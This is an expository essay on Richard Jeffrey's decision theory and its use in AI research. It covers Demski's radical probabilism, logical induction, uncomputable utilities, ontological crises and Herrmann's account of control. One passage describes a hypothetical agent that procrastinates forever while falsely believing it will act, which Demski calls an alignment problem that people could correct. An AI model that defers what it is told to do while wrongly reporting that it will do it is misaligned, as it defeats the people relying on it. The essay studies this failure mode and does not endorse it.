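*Radical Probabilism* connected this research with Jeffrey. Demski divided the classical view, which he called "dogmatic probabilism" after Jeffrey, into much the same assumptions that conditionalization rests on. His radical probabilist's beliefs still obey the laws of probability at any one time, but it doesn't have to be certain of what it has observed, keep its conditional probabilities fixed, or change its mind only in response to observations. Demski replaced these three assumptions with the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent. He thought the step from certain to uncertain observations was fairly minor. He was more interested in giving up the other two assumptions, because that lets an agent change its mind by thinking.

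The Dutch book for conditionalization doesn't rule this out, because the bookmaker has to know in advance how the agent will respond to the evidence. People often can't say how they would respond, but a program always follows some rule. Demski wrote part of the essay as a dialogue, in which a dogmatic probabilist argues that epistemology should supply a formula for updating, and that any formula is predictable, so it has to keep conditional probabilities rigid to avoid a Dutch book.

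Demski's answer depends on computation. A program's response to a proof may follow strictly from its code, but often nobody can predict the response without doing the same computation. The program can't anticipate the result of a calculation it hasn't finished. For instance, a quick test may make it very confident, without proof, that a large number is prime, and it then has to revise whatever depends on that number.

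A reader asked in the comments which bookmakers count, since one with a much bigger computer could simulate the program and take its money. In logical induction, only traders with polynomial-time strategies count. None of them can reliably work out the market's prices in advance, because a trader who could would be able to exploit the sentence that says its own price is below 50 cents. The protection therefore depends on the opponent, and Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that someone who has worked out consequences of your beliefs that you haven't can make a Dutch book against you.

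Demski added a requirement that keeps conditional probabilities relevant. Before the woman with the two urns draws a ball, her credence in urn 1 given a black ball is 3/7. If she draws a black ball and thinks about it, her credence may end up above or below 3/7, but before drawing she should expect it to average 3/7 in that case. The woman who planned to move to 9/10 violated this requirement. Demski didn't prove it, and warned that it might need further conditions.

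### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Demski's main example of what goes wrong without realizability is a woman who is evenly split between a 1/3 and a 2/3 probability of heads when the coin is fair. Because the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, her credence in each hypothesis keeps returning to 1/2, and the next toss always moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. Demski thinks a rational person would eventually notice this and give each new run of heads less weight.

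A defender of the classical view can reply that she still predicts reasonably well. A mixture of hypotheses that gives h an initial probability of π(h) gives any sequence of observations at least π(h) times the probability that h gives it. Measured in bits, where one bit is a factor of two, the mixture's total loss can exceed that of h by at most log₂(1/π(h)). Her total loss can therefore never exceed that of either hypothesis by more than one bit. Demski and Garrabrant accept this result, which is why AIXI's predictions do almost as well in the long run as those of any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable.

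But both of her hypotheses are bad, and if 500 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads, her predictions are about 85 bits worse than those of someone who thought the coin was fair. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, an agent's probabilities may also be uncalibrated, its estimates of averages and hidden variables may be poor, and it may misidentify causes. The guarantee covers only predictions, and the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

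In Demski's dialogue, the dogmatic probabilist proposes a better set of hypotheses. Laplace's rule of succession sets the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses at (h + 1)/(n + 2), which works for a coin with any fixed bias. Demski's Jeffrey answers with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. At the ends of the first four runs, the rule gives heads a probability of .86, .19, .83 and .17, and it keeps swinging forever. The dogmatist can add hypotheses about such runs, but Jeffrey can then invent another coin. Demski wasn't sure who would eventually win.

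Another reader asked whether the problem would disappear if the coin's probability of heads were .500001. The woman's credence would then converge, though the slight bias would take hundreds of billions of tosses to outweigh the random swings. But she would become certain that the probability was 2/3, and her predictions would be worse than if her credence had stayed at 1/2. Convergence isn't enough for good predictions, so a logical inductor also has to be calibrated, and the woman needs calibration more than convergence. Demski replied that his main concern was an adversary who exploits the system, but that in mathematics the problem is severe even without one, because an ordinary stream of proofs keeps moving the probabilities up and down.

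Some readers suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis to represent "I don't know". This is easy for the coin. If the woman gives an initial probability of .01 to a catch-all that predicts heads half the time, it will become more probable than the other two hypotheses after about 80 tosses, provided that heads and tails stay roughly equal. But this catch-all is just the missing hypothesis that the coin is fair. In a more complicated world, someone still has to decide what the catch-all predicts. Demski thought the suggestion useful but doubted that it could cover everything a radical probabilist does. He pointed out that people often lose confidence in a theory after a series of surprises, even when they have no alternative that predicted the surprises any better.

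Solomonoff induction and logical induction are also judged at different times. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence one item at a time, and its guarantee covers only its accuracy just before each item appears. If the items are a theorem prover's verdicts, a program that runs the same prover slightly faster gets a perfect score, even if its predictions about each theorem are uninformative until just before the proof. Logical induction assesses prices every day, so a trader can profit from a bad price long before the proof arrives.

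### Conditionalizing on the message

Another objection resembles C. I. Lewis's view. A program that processes images from an unreliable camera may be unsure what was in front of the camera, but it can be certain of the data it received. One reader proposed that the program should conditionalize on "my inference algorithm received a message about A", and allow for every fault in the camera and the wiring when it calculates how probable that message was. If the part of the machine that does the updating is itself faulty, it is no longer a Bayesian updater, and engineers can deal with such faults by running the calculation on several machines and comparing the results.

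Demski's Jeffrey had already argued in the dialogue that there is no place in a human being where observations are certain. The retina processes light before sending a signal to the brain, the optic nerve adds noise, and the visual cortex passes on an interpretation of what it receives. Even if a neuron carried an observation with 100% certainty, the next connection would reduce that to 99%. Emmy's camera, wires and memory are all parts of the world, and any of them can fail.

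This seems right about brains, but an engineer may still be able to choose a boundary. Demski liked the idea of doing away with the boundary but conceded that he hadn't seen Jeffrey provide a way to do it. In the essay, he says only that Jeffrey's theory fits the absence of a boundary less badly than its rival does. Even a program that accepts uncertain evidence has to receive it in some format, and that format creates a boundary too.

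His stronger reply was that the message method needs a model of everything that could corrupt the message, so it again depends on realizability. In practice, adding the camera's faults often makes the model only somewhat larger, as the reader thought, but Emmy's model would have to include the computer that stores it.

Another objection concerns virtual evidence, in which a person supplies likelihood ratios without a proposition for what she observed. A reader pointed out that a neighbour's phone call reporting a burglar alarm is an ordinary event, so someone can conditionalize on it and get exactly the result that Pearl's method gives. Demski agreed that a Bayesian could even treat "I have just made an update with these ratios" as an event. But the Bayesian would have to know the ratios first, and Bayes's theorem would then describe the change without helping her calculate it.

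He thought logical induction made the point better than any story about alarms. A logical inductor moves from one day's prices to the next by finding prices at which the orders of many traders balance, not by receiving a message to which it had already assigned probabilities. It can't conditionalize on those orders, because the same orders may balance at more than one set of prices. The only proposition that would produce exactly the right change is the one that states the new prices, and once the algorithm has found those, it has nothing left to calculate. The classical view can therefore describe the update but can't provide a method for making it. The dogmatic probabilist accepts this when the dialogue continues in the comments. He admits that he has no fully Bayesian treatment of logical uncertainty but still hopes for one.

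### How much of this was in Jeffrey

Demski claimed that radical probabilism contains most of the insights of logical induction, which is fair with respect to changes of belief. Both theories allow credences to change without a new observation, and neither requires conditional probabilities to stay rigid. In both, bets made at different times partly replace conditionalization as a constraint on how credences change.

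Jeffrey had no algorithm, though, and he assumed that a person's definite credences obey the laws of probability at each moment. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up that assumption, limited the bookmaker's computing power, and showed that a program could meet the resulting standard. They also answered a question Levi had raised about Jeffrey's rule, which takes its new probabilities as given. In a logical inductor, these probabilities come from competition between traders. A trader that has made money can bet more later, so methods with a good record have more influence on the price. This is a more definite account of skill than Jeffrey's appeal to training, although it works only where the deductive process eventually provides some feedback.

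Logical induction is further from Jeffrey than Demski's comparison suggests, in two ways. First, it has a privileged source of evidence. The deductive process never withdraws a theorem, and the price of every theorem goes to $1. If a faulty proof checker added a false sentence to the list, the algorithm would have no way to recover, like the person who conditionalized on "the ball is black" when it was dark green. This may be acceptable for proofs, but Jeffrey's theory was about uncertain observations, such as a glance by candlelight.

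The logical induction criterion also guarantees nothing about any finite period. The woman who gave Gielgud a credence of .6 while expecting that credence to average .5 the next day lost 10 cents to a bookmaker within two days, and Skyrms counted her as incoherent. A logical inductor could make the same mistake every day for a million days and still satisfy the criterion.

A logical inductor isn't fully embedded either. According to the discussion under Demski's essay, it trusts its own future prices as mathematically defined, but has no similar reason to trust whatever its computer will display tomorrow, because a cosmic ray might have changed the memory. One logical inductor also doesn't have to trust another about sentences that can never be proved or disproved, even if the other has been thinking for much longer.

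Posts on the same forum continue to cite the essay, including "Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI" (January 2025), "Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence" (February 2025) and "Legitimate Deliberation" (November 2025). Demski wrote in 2020 that he had also hoped for practical tools, such as a new version of information theory and a counterpart to Bayesian networks for beliefs that change with thinking, but had none to offer yet.

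## Utility for agents inside the world, 2020–2026

Logical induction lets a program revise its credences through reasoning, but a program that acts also needs utilities for possible outcomes. Jeffrey had assigned utility to propositions so that people would not have to evaluate complete possible worlds. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) recommended the same approach for embedded agents, a few months before his essay on radical probabilism. He later commented that both essays mostly conveyed insights Jeffrey seemed to have had decades earlier.

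### Utility as a function of complete worlds

Demski opposed a view he called reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, described by facts about particles or whatever else physics treats as basic. The view holds that a rational agent's preferences come from a utility function that assigns a number to each world. This function is computable, so a program can calculate a world's utility from its description to any desired accuracy.

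Demski had not seen anyone defend all of this in writing, and he knew he might be attacking a straw man. Ben Pace, who reviewed the essay, admitted he had held the view when he first read the essay. But the assumptions come naturally to a programmer. If an agent searches for actions with high utility, some part of it has to calculate that utility. If worlds consist of particles and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function must then be able to detect beauty in arrangements of particles.

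### A button that the agent can press on any day

Demski's example against computability is a button that an agent can press on any day of an endless future. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth –10. We can write a history of this world as an endless string of digits, with 1 for the day of the press and 0 for every other day.

No program can calculate the utility of every such history. Suppose one could, and it is run on the history that contains only 0s. It must print a number close to –10 after reading only finitely many digits, say the first million. A history where the agent first presses the button on day 1,000,001 starts with the same million digits, so the program would print the same number for it, although its utility is 10.

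The agent can still form an expectation of the utility and revise it. In Demski's illustration, the agent assigns probability 1/4 to pressing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, leaving 1/2 for never pressing it. After n days without a press, its probability of ever pressing the button is 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
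|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | –3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | –6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | –7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | –9.98 |

These figures are easy to compute, although no program can compute the utility function behind them. (This agent would press the button at once, because pressing it today has a desirability of 10 and waiting has a lower one.) In Jeffrey's terms, "I press the button some day" is a single proposition with a desirability of 10. The agent needs a probability for that proposition, but doesn't have to determine from a complete history whether it is true.

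One reader thought the example proved nothing against utility functions, because if all that matters is whether the agent ever presses the button, the function needs only two possible inputs, "pressed" and "never pressed", and is trivial to compute. Demski answered that the agent observes only whether it has pressed the button on a given day, so two possibilities are too few to represent its observations. He also suggested adding a small reward for each day that depended on that day's events, which would require more than two inputs. The reader's proposal is close to Jeffrey's theory, since it assigns utilities to coarse propositions and uses the agent's credences to evaluate everything else.

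Herrmann thinks people sometimes exaggerate the philosophical importance of Jeffrey's atomless algebra, because a theorist can still recover a utility function defined on possible worlds. Jeffrey wrote one down in 1977. Such a function is compatible with Demski's argument, which requires only that the agent not have to compute it. Demski later admitted that he had set up a false dichotomy to make several points at once. Beliefs and utilities can both attach directly to events, which makes it seem less strange that the underlying function on worlds might be uncomputable.

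### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Demski also argues that an agent whose utility function takes complete worlds as inputs has to know from the start what worlds are made of. If it begins with atoms and later learns about quarks, its function has no values for the worlds it now believes in. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis.

In Jeffrey's theory, propositions about tables have the same standing as propositions about quarks. An agent can assign a probability and a desirability to "the table is in the kitchen" without any view about what tables are made of. When it learns about quarks, it can add propositions about them to its algebra and keep the old ones, with their desirabilities.

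How much this helps depends on the case. The man at the canteen gave a meal with meat a desirability of –4. Suppose he then hears about meat grown from cells, and thinks that it makes up 1% of the meat he might be served. His –4 must now be the average of his desirabilities for animal meat and grown meat, weighted .99 and .01. If animal meat has a desirability of –4, so does grown meat. If animal meat has a desirability of –4.05, grown meat has one of about +1. He can keep his old values, but they don't determine what he should think of grown meat, because a tiny change in the value of animal meat allows a very different value for grown meat.

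### What the theory leaves out

A review published with the essay, apparently by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, agreed that changes of ontology are a real problem but said Jeffrey's framework offered at best a hint of a solution. A complete theory would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how the agent updates their desirabilities after an observation. It would then need proven results about such agents that give it some practical force. Demski seemed to expect logical induction to provide this, but the reviewer thought he had not shown that it could.

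The reviewer also said that the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps them and changes how an agent calculates expected utility. In infra-Bayesian theories, an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and judges an act by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution. The reviewer acknowledged that this solution has drawbacks too, mainly a "monotonicity principle", which restricts the preferences an agent can have.

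In the comments, a critic with a similar position explained how such an agent might deal with new physics. Its utility function would apply to familiar things such as people, and its hypotheses about what those things are made of would fill in the details without changing what the function applies to. Demski asked whether this agent would fear every unusual experiment, since it would have to prepare for the worst about any physics it didn't understand. The critic replied that the agent would also have more detailed hypotheses, so it would not be completely uncertain about physics.

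Demski then raised the problem of reconciling different human values, such as those of a classical economist and a hippie. Averaging them won't work, Demski argued, because the two outlooks largely concern different things. Combining them takes philosophical work, which may never be finished, so there may never be a fixed list of things for a utility function to apply to. The critic saw no reason why a mathematical theory of rationality should cover this. In the critic's view, people's preferences change over time, and an AI could learn how they change as it learns other facts.

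That may be enough for an AI that serves people, but the people still have to do the reconciling. Bradley, following Jeffrey, treated changes of preference as a matter of judgment, so he would probably agree with Demski that such changes belong to the theory of rationality. But neither Jeffrey nor Demski spelled out that judgment, as a programmer would have to.

### A harder version of the button

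Demski's expectations were easy to compute because he chose simple probabilities. The reviewer proposed a harder case. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, tossing a coin for each binary digit, and the agent will press the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The probability of a press on any particular day is computable, because in n steps the program can read at most n digits, and we can try every string of that length. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This number, Chaitin's constant, is uncomputable, so the agent's expected utility is too.

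In another exchange, Demski said that Jeffrey's framework doesn't require countable additivity, because an agent can't enforce it by adjusting finitely many beliefs. Countable additivity is the rule in standard probability theory that the probability of a one-time event happening on some day must equal the sum of its probabilities for day 1, day 2 and so on.

Without countable additivity, the agent may give "some day" any probability at least as high as the sum of the probabilities for the separate days. If that sum is .6 and the agent chooses .9, its probability of ever pressing the button falls from .9 towards .75 as days pass without a press. The agent can compute each probability along the way.

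However, Bolker's theorem includes a continuity axiom that connects "some day" with the series of days, so Demski would need a version of the theory that keeps the desirability axiom but drops continuity. The agent also has a leftover probability of .3 for pressing the button on some day but not on day 1, day 2 or any other particular day. It could keep expecting to press the button later and never do so.

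Demski acknowledged a similar problem in his preferred version of the theory. In it, traders bet on utility, an uncertain quantity, as they bet on sentences in a logical inductor. Shares in utility could pay out gradually as rewards arrive. Even shares that never paid out could have a price, as collectors' items do, and traders could exploit inconsistencies between that price and others. But if waiting brings some benefit, the agent may put off pressing the button forever. Its belief that it will eventually stop procrastinating is coherent but false, and logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about such questions. Demski called this an alignment problem, a problem of getting an AI to do what people want, and hoped that people could correct it by telling the agent to press the button now.

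The reviewer doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and thought researchers should first understand the computable ones. The critic in the comments added that with preferences like these there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, then whichever day the agent chooses, the next day would have been better. Demski did not want to rule out preferences that people might have. He suggested looking for a limit on how much an agent can lose, instead of a best policy.

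### Richness and austerity

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, defended Jeffrey's framework without relying on computability. They used two requirements from Herrmann's dissertation:

- Richness: a model of an agent must include every proposition she can consider, including propositions about herself.
- Austerity: the model must not include anything she thinks is impossible.

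Both requirements concern the world as she sees it. As Herrmann explains, the model can include angels if she believes there might be some.

Savage's theory fails both tests. The agent has no credences about her own acts, and she has to rank acts she thinks are impossible, such as one that produces nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory does better on both, because it treats her acts as propositions like any others and she ranks only combinations of her own propositions.

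Herrmann shows that this difference affects which preferences are rational. Suppose a woman would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week, and she is comparing two gambles on a coin toss. Both bring war if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, one brings the billion and the other brings fine weather. In Savage's theory, she must prefer the gamble with the billion. In Jeffrey's theory, she compares "war or the billion" with "war or fine weather". The following figures are illustrative, and we can treat war, the billion and fine weather as incompatible.

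| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | .001 | –10,000 |
| Fine weather | .5 | 10 |
| A billion dollars | .000001 | 1,000 |

"War or fine weather" has a desirability of about –10, because it very probably means fine weather. "War or the billion" has a desirability of about –9,989, because it almost certainly means war. She therefore prefers "war or fine weather", although she would rather have the billion than fine weather. This preference is reasonable if she is comparing pieces of news.

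A commenter replied that Savage's theory can be rich too, if we stretch the meanings of "state", "act" and "consequence", for example by not requiring a state to be a state of the external world. Another objected that events with probability zero can still happen. A physical constant, for example, may have an exact value even though every exact value has probability zero. An atomless algebra avoids this problem by including propositions about ranges of values, each with a positive probability, and none about exact values.

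Richness is harder to achieve when an agent loses track of time. In one commenter's example, a woman chooses each day for seven days between two envelopes, one of which contains $100. Chance determines where the money is on the first day. After that, the organizer puts it in the envelope she didn't choose the day before. She forgets each choice and has no way to randomize. If she gives "the money is in envelope 1 today" a credence of 1/2 and picks that envelope every day, she expects to win $350 but can win only on the first day. But if she decides the money is usually in envelope 2 and picks that one instead, it will usually be in envelope 1.

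Someone who was evidently one of the authors replied that "today" needs a precise meaning and that richness only requires the model to include whatever credences the woman has. In some such cases, she may be unable to have a stable credence. A logical inductor avoids a similar problem with sentences about its own prices, but she can't because her choices are predictable.

Herrmann and colleagues also distinguish a framework for representing beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing acts. Someone can use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework without following Jeffrey's rule of choosing the act with the highest desirability. Joyce, for example, combined the framework with a causal rule. On this view, even if Newcomb's problem refutes Jeffrey's rule, it doesn't refute his framework.

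### Valuing what did not happen

One commenter thought austerity had a "weird relationship with counterfactuals". If a model excludes everything the agent has ruled out, it's unclear how she can think about what would have happened if she had acted differently.

The author who replied considered this restriction an advantage. In the reply's example, a woman chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing. She picks the empty room and thinks, "I should have chosen the other one." If she will face similar choices later, the useful part of this thought is what she has learned about them. The author conceded that not every counterfactual can be reinterpreted this way.

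The commenter was more worried about counterfactual mugging. In the usual version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth (.5 × $10,000) − (.5 × $100) = $4,950. But once she learns that the coin landed tails, her model no longer includes "the coin landed heads", and paying only costs her $100.

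The commenter also mentioned a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. An agent who would take both boxes therefore finds the second one empty and gets only $1,000. The commenter suggested that an austere agent would do badly the first time and then change her decision procedure to do better in similar situations.

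That would help in later rounds but wouldn't give her a reason to pay for the coin that has already landed tails. In Jeffrey's framework, she can deal with this before the toss, when "I will pay if it lands tails" is a proposition with a high desirability that she can try to make true, for instance by signing a contract. Updateless decision theory, which some AI researchers favour, has her evaluate policies by her credences from before the toss even after she has seen the result, so it must keep "heads" in the model. People who think she should pay will see this as a reason to relax austerity.

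### Five dollars or ten

Similar trouble arises with acts that an agent is sure it won't perform. Demski and Garrabrant's program took a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill, partly because it had proved that if it took the $10, it would get nothing. That conditional was true only because the program did not take the $10. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem.

If acts are propositions with probabilities, Jeffrey's formula can block the mistake. Suppose the program assigns probability .01 to taking the $10. The conditional "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true whenever it takes the $5, so its probability is at least .99. But the desirability of taking the $10 depends on the probability of getting nothing given that the program takes the $10. That probability can still be 0, so the desirability can still be 10.

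This works only while taking the $10 has a positive probability. If the program proves that it will take the $5, the desirability of taking the $10 becomes undefined, and austerity removes that option from the model. Bolker left out such propositions because he thought nobody should have to rank things they believe can't happen. Here the program rules out taking the $10 because of its reasoning about itself, even though the bill is still there.

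Even if the program gives taking the $10 a positive probability, it may still choose badly. Suppose it thinks that if it took the $10, there would be a 90% chance that a hardware fault had made it do so and would also make it drop both bills. Taking the $10 then has a desirability of only 1, so the program takes the $5. Its credences are coherent but wrong, and it never finds out because it never takes the $10. If the program thinks faults are rare, a causal rule would do better, because it would use the overall probability of a fault instead of the 90%, as it did for the smoker's gene.

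Demski's market might not correct the mistake either. Traders can bet on what will happen if the agent takes the $10, but if it takes the $5, those bets are void. Demski noted that such a market gets feedback only about the action the agent takes. He thought this feedback might be enough under certain assumptions, and also considered having people give feedback about the alternatives.

### Which acts are up to the agent

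In this example, someone outside the model has decided that the program's options are taking the $5 and taking the $10. Herrmann sees this as the main gap in Jeffrey's framework. Jeffrey wrote in 1977 that deliberation involves "identifying your options" as well as clarifying preferences. But in his theory, an act is just a proposition the agent can make true if she pleases. Her credences and desirabilities don't show which propositions those are, so the framework still falls short of richness.

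Herrmann's solution is to test how an agent's beliefs would change if she learned more. She regards a set of alternatives as under her control if their probabilities would follow their desirabilities. In his example, the Titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight the god Apollo. Hyperion thinks fighting is worthwhile if Apollo is alone, but not if his sister Artemis helps him. If Hyperion regards fighting as under his control, his probability of fighting should fall when he learns that Artemis will help and rise when he learns that she won't. He might also want an eclipse more if Artemis were going to help, but learning that she will help wouldn't make him think one more likely.

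This test doesn't mention causes. On Herrmann's account, control is a feature of Hyperion's uncertainty about which possible world is actual. It isn't a feature of any single world, since in each one Hyperion either fights or doesn't. Herrmann compares this to de Finetti's view of chance, on which a coin's chance of landing heads reflects a pattern in someone's credences and is not a further fact about the coin.

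He leaves open whether passing the test is enough for control, and an agent may pass it by accident. A woman who believes that fate arranges the weather to suit her plans might expect sunshine whenever she learns something that makes it more desirable, without thinking that the weather is up to her. The test also requires each option to have a positive probability, so the program fails if it has proved that it will take the $5. That failure is a correct sign that something has gone wrong, but the test doesn't fix the problem.

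Herrmann also sets aside the limits of real agents and assumes perfect coherence. His agents are part of the world, but he doesn't ask how they can reason about it with limited computing power. He does let them treat mathematical falsehoods as possible until they rule them out, as Hacking had suggested, so that they can learn by finishing a computation.

A commenter on the 2025 post wanted to model agents that start with incomplete or circular preferences and then make themselves coherent. The reply was that the standard Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume complete and consistent preferences, but someone could weaken them and still use propositions as the objects of preference.

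### Probability as a part of preference

The farmer's ranking of rain and a dry week fits a credence in rain of either .5 or .75, if her desirabilities change to match. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory on the forum where Demski published his essays, used this feature of Bolker's theorem to illustrate an idea from another contributor, Wei Dai. On this view, an agent's probabilities are one aspect of its decision procedure; they determine its preferences together with its utilities, and neither is more objective than the other.

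Nesov calls the change from one pair of functions to another a "Jeffrey–Bolker rotation". We can picture it by plotting each proposition as a point, with its probability P(X) on the horizontal axis and v(X), its probability times its desirability, on the vertical axis. Its desirability is then the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Turning the diagram slightly and rescaling it changes the probabilities and desirabilities but not the order of the slopes. We must stop before any line becomes vertical, because its point would have a probability of zero. If desirabilities are unlimited in both directions, some lines are already as close to vertical as we like, so we can't turn the diagram at all.

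In Nesov's view, an agent can't believe whatever it likes, because once its preferences are fixed, it can't use probabilities that conflict with them. He also limits the claim to cases where the agent's decision procedure is already given. Someone who starts with the world and only a vague idea of how to act in it would have to treat probability much more as a subject of its own.

Bolker's theorem gives this view only modest support. The farmer's probabilities can vary widely only because she cares about so little. Suppose she cares equally about the next 100 weeks, thinks rain in each is independent of rain in the others, and values each wet week at 1 and each dry week at –1. Her desirabilities then range from –100 to 100, and her probability of rain this week must be between .495 and .505. An agent who cares about a longer future would have even less freedom. The farmer would have none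 if she made the single judgment that rain is as likely as heads, which she can do without consulting her preferences.

Wei Dai's idea does not depend on the theorem, however. Even if an agent's preferences fit only one probability function, that function may be just a part of how the agent makes decisions, and the theorem can't show whether it is more than that.
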